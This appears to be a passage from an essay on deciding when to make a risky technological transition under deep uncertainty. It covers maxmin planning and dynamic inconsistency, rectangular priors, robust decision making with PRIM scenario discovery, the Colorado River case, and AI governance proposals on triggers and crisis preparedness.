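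| Year of decision | Success if they go now | Best further wait (years) | Success with that wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 29.6 | 70.2% |
| 29.6 | 72.4% | 19.0 | 79.6% |
| 48.6 | 81.1% | 13.9 | 84.5% |
| 62.6 | 85.7% | 11.0 | 87.5% |

Each time the planned date arrives, the planner postpones the transition again, but by less than before. After eleven postponements, the planner makes the transition in year 117.6, the best date if A is true.

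Each step looks like an improvement to the planner taking it, but judged from today, the whole sequence is worse than going immediately. Going today takes no planning and guarantees a 50 percent chance of success under either hypothesis, whereas waiting 117.6 years leaves a 31 percent chance if B is true. The planner ends up with this lower guarantee despite using the most cautious rule available.

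The cause is easy to see if we split the success probability at the moment of re-planning. For a planner who waits t years and then another s years, it is

S(t + s) = e^(−ht) × e^(−hs) × (1 − p0 e^(−k(t + s)))

The factor e^(−ht) is the chance of surviving the first t years. It counts heavily against B when the planner makes the original plan, because the chance of surviving 29.6 years is 97 percent under A but only 74 percent under B. That is why the planner doesn't want to wait longer.

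Once those years have passed, the planner has survived them whichever hypothesis is true, so the chance of surviving them no longer enters the calculation. Making the transition immediately now has a 94.5 percent chance of success under B and a 72.4 percent chance under A. A is the worst case again, and under A more waiting still helps. Waiting another year would do as much harm as before if B is true, but the planner now bases the decision only on A.

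A Bayesian avoids this because survival also changes the weights. One who starts with a 57 percent probability on A also plans to make the transition after 29.6 years. Surviving that long raises the probability of A to 63 percent, which exactly offsets the missing factor, so they go as planned. The maxmin planner's set contains certainty in A and certainty in B, and no evidence can change either.

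The postponement is much smaller if the priors in the set are less extreme. Suppose they give A probabilities between 40 and 60 percent. The initial plan is still to go after 29.6 years. By then, updating has moved the range to between 47 and 66 percent, so the planner waits another 6.3 years and goes in year 36. That is the best date under the prior that initially gave A 60 percent. A planner who keeps re-planning always ends up going on the date that is best under the prior that gives A the highest probability.

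Milder forms of ambiguity aversion have the problem too. A planner who uses the smooth rule with a logarithmic f and equal starting weights intends to wait 21.6 years. If they update the weights by Bayes' rule and re-plan continually, they end up waiting 28.9 years.

### Rectangular sets

Epstein and Schneider showed that, under axioms requiring maxmin preferences at every stage, a person's choices are dynamically consistent, and so avoid these reversals, only if the person updates each prior separately and the set of priors is "rectangular".

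Each prior consists of a belief about the next step and a belief about everything after it. A set of priors is rectangular if combining the first part of any prior in the set with the second part of any other always gives a prior that is also in the set. The easiest way to build a rectangular set is to write down a range of beliefs for each next step and include every way of combining them. If a set isn't rectangular, the planner can enlarge it by adding the missing combinations.

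The set containing only A and B isn't rectangular. Making it rectangular adds a world that neither hypothesis describes, with B's high background hazard in every year of the wait and A's high transition risk at the end. (It also adds worlds in which the hazard switches between high and low from year to year.) The world with both high risks is the bad corner of the example ranges and the worst case at every date, so the planner waits 20.3 years and then makes the transition.

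The planner keeps to this plan because the same combination remains the worst case throughout. Under that combination, waiting helps until the transition risk falls to h/(h + k), or one third. This threshold doesn't depend on how long the planner has already waited, so leaving the past hazard out of the comparison doesn't change the result.

The enlargement adds a worst case that the planner had left out on purpose. Going after 20.3 years gives a 65 percent chance of success under A and 76 percent under B, while going after 29.6 years gives 70 percent under both. If the planner was right to consider only A and B, consistency has lowered the guaranteed chance of success by five percentage points. Slides by Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, describe the enlargement as adding new experts to the original group. Here the new expert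 takes the more pessimistic view on each question and has no more evidence than the other two.

Whether this drawback is too large depends on whether the planner had a good reason to leave that corner out. The full ranges in the example already include the corner, so the worst-case date of 20.3 years was consistent from the start.

Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that in their urn example, enlarging the set of priors until it is rectangular makes the person prefer "red or green" from the beginning. This removes the inconsistency by reversing the choice that ambiguity aversion was supposed to explain. They conclude that dynamic consistency is problematic in some settings but more natural where people already think one step at a time, as when an investor believes only that the chance of a rise next period lies within some interval. A planner thinks this way if she believes the background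 hazard could be anything from 0.001 to 0.01 next year, whatever it was this year, but not if she believes it is fixed and unknown.

In *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) give a similar condition for the smooth rule. Huang and Yu point out that the Hurwicz rule remains dynamically inconsistent even when the set of priors is rectangular.

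In the small model's enlarged set, the worst case has a high hazard and the best case has a low one, so survival removes a different factor from each and changes the balance between them. The effect is slight in this model. With α = 0.5, the planner intends to wait 22.4 years but makes the transition after 22.1.

### Commitment, foresight and loyalty to the plan

A planner who wants to keep the original set can instead try to control their later choices. The next table compares the results for A and B, with all chances of success judged as of today.

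| How the planner decides | Goes after (years) | Success if A | Success if B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the original plan | 29.6 | 70% | 70% |
| Re-plans whenever the date arrives | 117.6 | 85% | 31% |
| Enlarges the set until it is rectangular | 20.3 | 65% | 76% |
| Foresees later choices, deciding every ten years | 30 | 70% | 70% |
| Foresees later choices, deciding every year | 43 | 76% | 62% |

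Committing to a date gives the best guarantee. A government might fix the date by law or treaty, though few governments can bind their successors for 30 years. A fixed date also prevents the government from acting on useful evidence, such as a failed safety test. The commitment would have to list in advance which kinds of evidence can change the date, and exclude survival so far.

A planner who cannot commit to a plan can still predict what they will do later and allow for it. Economists call this consistent planning and usually describe it as a game between a person's present and future selves. Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, shows that it can instead be based on assumptions about one person's preferences between decision trees, which are diagrams of future choices and events.

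Suppose the planner reconsiders every ten years. Working backwards, we find that they would go in year 60 but wait in years 40 and 50. So in year 30 they must choose between going then and going in year 60. Going in year 30 gives a worst-case chance of success of 72.6 percent, and waiting until year 60 gives 71.9 percent, so they would go. The planner can therefore safely plan today to wait 30 years, because they will not delay further when year 30 comes.

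This is close to the original plan only by luck. If the planner reconsiders every year, the same reasoning leads to a transition in year 43 and lowers the guarantee to 62 percent. Foresight prevents the worst of the postponement, but it makes the date depend on how often the planner reconsiders, which has nothing to do with the risks.

Huang and Yu apply consistent planning to the Hurwicz rule. They start with any stopping policy, work out how a planner would respond if all the planner's future selves followed it, and repeat with that response as the new policy. In the class of problems they study, this always converges to a policy that no future self wants to abandon.

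A planner can also choose an updating rule that keeps the original plan optimal. In *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) apply Bayes' rule to only some of the priors, selected according to the decision at hand. Suppose the set contains every mixture of A and B. If the planner drops the mixtures that originally gave A more than 57 percent, going in year 29.6 is still the best choice when that year arrives. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* also provides consistent updating rules for smooth, variational and regret-based preferences.

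This keeps the plan and the Ellsberg choices, but the reason for dropping those priors is suspicious. Surviving for 29.6 years is modest evidence for A, favouring it over B by about 1.3 to 1, yet the planner discards the priors that were most confident in A because keeping them would change the plan. Maximum-likelihood updating makes the opposite mistake by keeping only the priors that were most confident in A.

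Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of decision-making developed by some AI safety researchers, avoids dropping any priors. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a small working version. Its agent uses the maxmin rule but keeps a record of the possibilities that each observation rules out. Each hypothesis has a scale factor for the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, and an offset for any value on the branches that did not happen.

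In the timing problem the offset is zero, because a background catastrophe is worth nothing. The scale factors are 0.97 for A and 0.74 for B, which are exactly the survival chances that dropped out when the planner re-planned. Putting them back restores the original comparison, and the agent goes after 29.6 years. But the factors work in an odd direction. Because B made survival less likely, its scores stay lower, and under a worst-case rule a lower score means more influence. Evidence against B therefore helps to keep B in charge of the decision. (Aryal and colleagues tested their agent on simpler problems than this one.)

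Both of these methods keep dynamic consistency by giving up consequentialism. (*Dynamic decision making under ambiguity* reports an experiment on which of these two principles people abandon.) Two governments in year 30 could have the same evidence and face the same risks, yet one would go ahead because it had planned to, while the other, which had never made a plan, would wait another 19 years. That is uncomfortable, but it seems better than a cautious policy that ends with a 31 percent guarantee.

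### Does Bostrom's model postpone for ever?

Online commenters on Bostrom's paper raised an objection that sounds like the same problem. Suppose the model recommends a delay of three years. A year later, the people then alive still have an average of 40 years left, so running the model again should give another three-year delay, and the launch would never happen.

This leaves out the fall in transition risk during the wait. In Bostrom's formula, the best delay is 1/r times the logarithm of a multiple of the initial risk p0, where r is the rate of safety improvement. A year of safety work multiplies p0 by e^(−r), which subtracts r from the logarithm and shortens the delay by exactly one year. In the earlier example, with an initial risk of 50 percent and a yearly improvement of 10 percent, the best delay was 9.4 years. A year later, the risk is 45 percent and the best delay is 8.4 years. The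 model is dynamically consistent because it uses a single set of parameter values and a constant death rate.

The objection would be right if the risk stayed at 50 percent while the planner kept expecting it to fall by 10 percent a year. This could happen if developers kept building more capable systems during the wait and safety work only kept pace. Each year the formula would again give a wait of 9.4 years, but only because the planner never corrected the forecast. If the planner corrected it to show no improvement in safety, the best choice in the same model would be to launch at once.

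Bostrom discusses other ways a delay could become permanent. People often discount the near future much more steeply than the distant future, so they may postpone the launch when its date arrives, then do the same at the next date. A delay could also become permanent even if each person's preferences are consistent over time. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may prefer to wait for decades, and by then a new group with the same preference will have replaced them.

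Bostrom thinks competition between developers would probably prevent this kind of endless delay. The danger is greater with a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over timing. Such a body would also be best able to carry out a long, planned wait, so the rules for ending the wait would matter as much as the planned date.

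## Stress-testing strategies and finding where they fail

The rules in the earlier sections start from hypotheses about h, k and p0 and work towards a date or a range of dates. Robust decision making instead starts with a proposed strategy and uses a computer to search for conditions under which it would fail. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed the method around 2000, and *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) gave the founding account of it.

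### A procedure instead of a formula

The people affected by a decision first agree on what they want, what they could do, what they don't know, and a model that connects these. Analysts then run the model for each strategy under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, which they call futures. They search the results for the conditions that separate success from failure. The participants use those conditions to change the strategy or propose a new one, and the analysts test the result.

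Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, describe an early example in which Robalino and Lempert examined whether governments should subsidise clean technology as well as taxing carbon. They built a model of how people adopt new energy technologies and chose 1,611 combinations of parameter values to represent the possible futures. Adding subsidies to the tax could work better than the tax alone if people differed in their preferences and if either the technologies became much cheaper with wider use or people learned something by using them. Robalino and Lempert brought in probabilities only after finding this, to show how likely such conditions and severe climate damage would have to be for the combined policy to be the better choice.

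To rank options by expected value, people must first agree on the probabilities. Stress-testing doesn't require this. Two planners who will never agree about the background hazard can still agree that a certain plan does badly when h is high and p0 is low. They then only have to argue about whether that combination is likely enough to worry about. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) states the aim as better decisions rather than better predictions.

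One disadvantage of the procedure is that two groups could both follow it carefully and choose different strategies, since it leaves the final trade-offs to them. It is also slow, because someone has to turn the participants' informal descriptions into a working model. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) used a language model to draft such models for two textbook problems and got acceptable results after a few rounds of human correction.

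### Searching for the conditions of failure

Scenario discovery is the search for the conditions under which a strategy fails. Analysts decide what counts as failure, mark every run of the model as a success or a failure, and look for a simple region of the parameter space that contains most of the failures and few of the successes. That region is the "scenario", which people can name and discuss.

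The usual search algorithm is PRIM, the patient rule induction method. It starts with a box that contains every run, then tries cutting a thin slice off the top or bottom of each parameter's range. According to the documentation for TMIP-EMAT, a modelling package, the algorithm keeps the cut that most improves the concentration of interesting cases, and repeats this until it meets a stopping rule. This process is called peeling. The method is "patient" because each slice is small, often a tenth of the remaining data or less.

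Three measures describe the resulting box. Coverage is the share of all failures that lie inside it. Density is the share of the runs inside it that are failures. Interpretability is how easily people can understand the box, and it usually gets worse as the box restricts more parameters. Peeling raises density but tends to lower coverage, so the analyst has to decide when to stop.

EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* shows the trade-off with an example that follows earlier work by Bryant and Lempert. Of 882 runs, 89 are of interest. The first box contains 45 runs, all of them of interest, so its density is 100 percent and its coverage is 51 percent. But it restricts six parameters, which is a lot to keep in mind during a discussion.

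### A 25-year wait at the eight corners

The small model has few enough parameters to stress-test a plan by hand. Suppose someone proposes waiting 25 years, which is almost exactly the minimax-regret delay. We test this plan in eight futures, one for each corner of the example ranges. It fails in a future if its regret there (its shortfall from the best attainable chance of success) is above 0.10.

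| h | k | p0 | Success after 25 years | Best attainable | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.916 | 0.918 | 0.002 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.5 (A) | 0.680 | 0.847 | **0.167** |
| 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.975 | 0.980 | 0.006 |
| 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.972 | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.1 (B) | 0.732 | 0.900 | **0.168** |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.543 | 0.544 | 0.002 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.778 | 0.918 | **0.139** |
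| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.776 | 0.847 | 0.071 |

Three of the eight corners fail, so the starting box has a density of 37.5 percent. Each parameter has only two values here, so every cut removes half of the corners. Keeping only high h raises the density to 50 percent, with a coverage of two thirds. Keeping only low p0 or only low k gives the same result.

If the algorithm breaks the tie by keeping high h, its next cut keeps low p0. The resulting box holds two corners, both failures, so the density rises to 100 percent and the coverage stays at two thirds. Starting with low p0 leads to the same box. Starting with low k does not produce a useful box, because no second cut raises the density above 50 percent and a third cut leaves only one failure. PRIM chooses each cut without considering later ones, so analysts often run it several times and compare the boxes.

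| Region | Corners inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 8 | 3 | 100% | 37.5% |
| High h | 4 | 2 | 67% | 50% |
| High h and low p0 | 2 | 2 | 67% | 100% |
| Low h, low k and high p0 | 1 | 1 | 33% | 100% |

A 25-year wait is a bad plan if the background risk is high and the transition is already fairly safe. The remaining failure, hypothesis A, needs a separate box that restricts all three parameters.

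The planner can now ask how likely the main scenario would have to be to change the decision. Going today instead of waiting 25 years gains an average of 14.5 percentage points at the scenario's two corners and loses an average of 17.7 points at the other six. If the corners within each group are equally likely, waiting is better unless the scenario has a probability above 55 percent. This threshold is easier to debate than a full prior over h, k and p0, although it still depends on the equal weights within each group.

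The scenario depends heavily on the definition of failure. Suppose the plan fails when its chance of success is below 0.70, regardless of how well other dates would do. The failures are now A and the bad corner, where h is high, k is low and p0 is high. The box "low k and high p0" contains exactly these two cases, so its coverage and density are both 100 percent. The first scenario suggests hurrying, while this one suggests putting more effort into safety research. At the bad corner, the 25-year wait has almost no regret because no date does much better, but a 54 percent chance of success would still alarm most people.

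With a regret threshold, the scenario also depends on which dates are feasible. If nobody could delay the transition by more than 40 years, the best attainable chance under A would be 0.745, the regret of a 25-year wait would fall to 0.065, and A would no longer count as a failure.

### Good enough in most cases

People who use robust decision making often choose strategies by robust satisficing, which means picking the one with acceptable results across the widest range of futures. If the lowest acceptable chance of success is 70 percent, a 25-year wait is good enough at six of the eight corners, a 30-year wait at seven and a 40-year wait at four. The 30-year wait looks best, but it barely meets the threshold under B, where its chance of success is 70.02 percent. Only delays between 29.1 and 30.0 years are good enough at seven corners.

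| Success required | Most corners that can pass | Delays that achieve this (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 0–48.1 |
| 60% | 7 | 12.1–47.1 |
| 70% | 7 | 29.1–30.0 |
| 75% | 6 | 4.1–22.1 |
| 80% | 6 | 6.0–14.5 |

Raising the standard from 70 to 75 percent makes the planner give up on A, so a five-year wait replaces a 30-year wait among the best choices. A planner who can't explain why 70 percent is acceptable but 69 percent isn't will therefore have trouble defending the chosen date.

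Mogensen and Thorstad defend robust satisficing with an argument based on voting. They treat the credal set as a committee of probability distributions. In their view, the maxmin and Hurwicz rules depend only on the most extreme members, while E-admissibility permits an option if even one member ranks it best. It seems better to count how many members support each option.

The committee could vote by plurality, with each member backing only its favourite. This resembles the domain criterion, which Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s and which inspired the robustness measures used at RAND. But plurality voting splits votes between similar options. Suppose 60 percent of a committee prefers a mix of carbon taxes and subsidies, and 40 percent prefers a tax alone. The mix wins, but if someone divides it into two versions with different subsidies and each gets 30 percent, the tax alone wins. In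 the timing problem, each of the eight corners has a different best date, so eight dates get one vote each.

Under approval voting, each member supports every option they find acceptable, so similar options do not take votes from each other. Robust satisficing likewise judges each option by whether it is acceptable. Mogensen and Thorstad argue that the standard of acceptability has to be a fixed level rather than the regret measure that RAND researchers usually prefer, because a regret measure would bring back the menu dependence of minimax regret. They also think a fixed standard suits global catastrophes better, because a regret measure can count a disaster as acceptable if no available option would have prevented it.

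They don't claim to have settled the matter. Approval voting may be better than plurality voting but worse than some method that needs no threshold. We can't judge from experience either, because nobody has yet seen how decisions made this way turn out over several generations.

### Does counting cases hide a prior?

Saying that a plan works in "most" futures means counting them, which gives each future the same weight. This looks very like the uniform prior that the method was supposed to avoid. Mogensen and Thorstad take the objection seriously. As Savage pointed out, if the weights on the distributions are probabilities, then averaging over them gives a single probability for each outcome, and the planner may as well maximise expected value.

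They reply that the weights need not be probabilities. Probability must be distributed over possibilities of which exactly one is true. If the evidence supports only an imprecise belief, the right response to it is the whole set of distributions, and no member of the set is the "true" one. The size of a part of the set then measures how much support an option has, not how likely anything is.

This works only for sets of distributions. Most applications count states of the world, and exactly one of those is true. Mogensen and Thorstad admit that the objection is harder to escape in such cases, which include the eight corners. Adding the reference values gives each parameter three possible values and makes 27 combinations. With 0.70 as the standard, a wait of just under 30 years passes in 23 of them, and so does every wait between about 10 and 22 years. Adding points in the middle has turned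 a clear winner into a tie, although the ranges and the standard are unchanged.

The objection is weaker against scenario discovery. The region "high h and low p0" is where the 25-year plan fails at the corners, however likely anyone thinks that region is. But coverage and density are shares of the runs that the analyst chose to make, so a density of 50 percent does not mean a 50 percent chance of failure.

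### Managing the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to nearly 40 million people in the south-western United States, and seven states share it with Mexico. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the river's main dams, and the seven states finished a study of the river's future in 2012. Analysts simulated the river system up to 2060 in 23,508 futures, each combining a possible streamflow with one of six scenarios for demand and one of two for how the reservoirs would operate. One of the main failures they looked for was Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, dropping below 1,000 feet above sea level.

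Scenario discovery reduced these thousands of runs to two conditions. The states downstream were vulnerable if the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and its flow during an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) These conditions were plausible. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026), the average flow was 14.6 million acre-feet from 1906 to 2024 and only 13.0 million from 1988 onwards.

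The analysts then tested four packages of measures, such as conservation, desalination and wastewater reuse. Each year in a simulation, a manager checked the levels of the two main reservoirs and the past five years of streamflow, and added the next measure in the package when these fell too low. In futures with declining supply, the two packages that protected Lake Mead best cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. A package that gave more weight to the environment cost about $5 billion a year but protected the lake less well.

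In a 2015 follow-up study, Evan Bloom compared adaptive strategies of this kind with two fixed ones. Keeping the current management led to high regret in dry futures, and carrying out every measure led to high regret in wet ones. The adaptive strategies avoided both extremes, though they still led to too little construction in the driest futures and too much in the wettest. Bloom also found that if a severe decline in supply had a probability of about 30 percent or more, none of the packages was likely to be enough.

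The agency used the approach again to plan operations after 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation explains that scientists disagree about how likely different streamflows are, so its analysis does not assign probabilities to them. The agency tested each plan against 400 streamflow sequences. An abstract (2026) for a user meeting of RiverWare, the modelling software the agency uses, describes the same framework for the final environmental statement.

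The agency's choice of sequences shows why the objection about hidden priors matters in practice. It kept 200 sequences from three sources and used an algorithm to pick 200 more that were as different as possible from those already chosen. Before the last 150 picks, it removed 996 very wet sequences from a pool of 5,600, so that doubtful high flows would not make the collection wetter. Removing them may well have been sensible, but it was a judgement about which futures deserve weight. About half of the final 400 are drier than the average since 1988. A plan that copes well with drought will succeed in more of them than it would have in a wetter collection.

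Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don’t go far enough* (2026) reported that some experts found the flow estimates too optimistic about climate change and the proposed cuts too small under some scenarios. The analysis did not produce agreement among the states. A stress test can show which plans fail in a drought, but the states were also arguing about who should go without water. The final statement came out in July 2026 after years of stalled negotiations, and *From 'draconian' to 'disappointed,' reactions flow in on new fed plan* (Cohen, 2026) described an unhappy reception.

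In August, the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) announced a ten-year framework that permits a broad range of operations. It left room for revision by including detailed guidelines for only the first two years.

### Signposts for a transition

In strategies like the water manager's, the planner monitors a signpost, such as the level of a reservoir, and acts when it reaches a set value, called the trigger. In the timing problem, the natural signpost is the transition risk.

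Suppose that instead of waiting 25 years, the planner makes the transition as soon as tests put the risk at 10 percent or less, or after 60 years at the latest. At the four corners where p0 is 0.1, the planner makes the transition today. At those where p0 is 0.5, the planner waits 8 years if safety improves quickly and 60 if it improves slowly. No corner now fails, and the greatest regret is 8 percentage points.

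The next step is to search for counterexamples among the futures that the first test left out, and one turns up quickly. If h is 0.01, k is 0.02 and p0 is 0.3, making the transition today gives a 70 percent chance of success. Under the rule, the planner waits 55 years for the risk to fall to 10 percent, by which time the chance of success is 52 percent. The first test missed this case because none of the corners has a moderate initial risk.

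A higher trigger and an earlier deadline reduce the problem. The table compares the three strategies, and its last column covers every combination in the example ranges.

| Strategy | Corners with regret above 0.10 | Greatest regret at the corners | Greatest regret anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait 25 years | 3 | 0.168 | 0.168 |
| Go at 10% risk, or after 60 years | 0 | 0.080 | 0.182 |
| Go at 15% risk, or after 40 years | 2 | 0.127 | 0.128 |

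The third strategy still fails at two corners, but its maximum regret is about four points lower than that of the best fixed date. It does better because it lets the planner go early if the transition turns out to be safe and wait if it doesn't, without requiring prior agreement on p0 or k.

All of this assumes that someone can measure the transition risk. If tests detect only half of it, the planner makes the transition when the true risk is 30 percent, and the greatest regret rises to 27 points, much higher than it would be after waiting 25 years. The tests in Bostrom's model could not reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one, so an error of this size is quite possible. An adaptive strategy depends on accurate signposts, so a planner who doubts the tests has a reason to prefer a fixed date.

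The failure conditions can also suggest ways to change the parameters during the wait, which may matter more than choosing the date well. A planner worried about "high h and low p0" could work on treaties or vaccines that lower the background hazard, making it less dangerous to wait. One worried about "low k and high p0" could spend more on safety research.

### Use in AI governance

Work on AI governance in 2026 has mostly recommended this method or borrowed parts of it. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) contrasts it with planning that depends on accurate forecasts. Mengesha notes that AI companies' safety policies already contain triggers, but these are mostly internal and technical, and proposes a public registry in which companies, cloud providers and government agencies would state in advance how they would respond to a set of scenarios, including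 what would trigger action and what resources they would commit. The paper does not simulate any strategy.

Sarma and colleagues similarly advise governments to treat forecasts of advanced AI as scenarios to prepare for and to set clear triggers for reassessing their plans. Their example triggers include AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own and AI automating more than half of AI research. These signposts track the pace of AI progress but would give a planner little information about the transition risk or how quickly preparation is reducing it.

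Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, come closer to an actual stress test. They ask what a government would need to be able to do in a wide range of AI crises, from loss of control over a system to AI-assisted biological attacks. To avoid picking only familiar scenarios, they choose ones that cover every combination of a few features, such as whether the harm was intended. They cite American emergency planning as a warning, because 12 of its 15 national scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. Here too, choosing scenarios by hand introduced a hidden prior.

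In their pilot, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Most of the decision rules they tried ranked mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries as the top two. If that result holds, a government could begin preparing before deciding how cautious to be. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright, which favoured containing AI systems already in use. The ratings are the team's own judgements rather than a model's output, and the team considers the specific ranking tentative.

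The pilot also concerns how to respond to a crisis, not when to make a transition. A stress test of the timing decision would need a model of how preparation lowers the risk, and the small model's constant k is a crude substitute for one. Robust decision making can work with a crude model as long as analysts vary its assumptions widely, including the form of the model. They could simulate futures in which safety progress comes in a burst at the end or stops, and see which proposed delays still give an acceptable chance of success.
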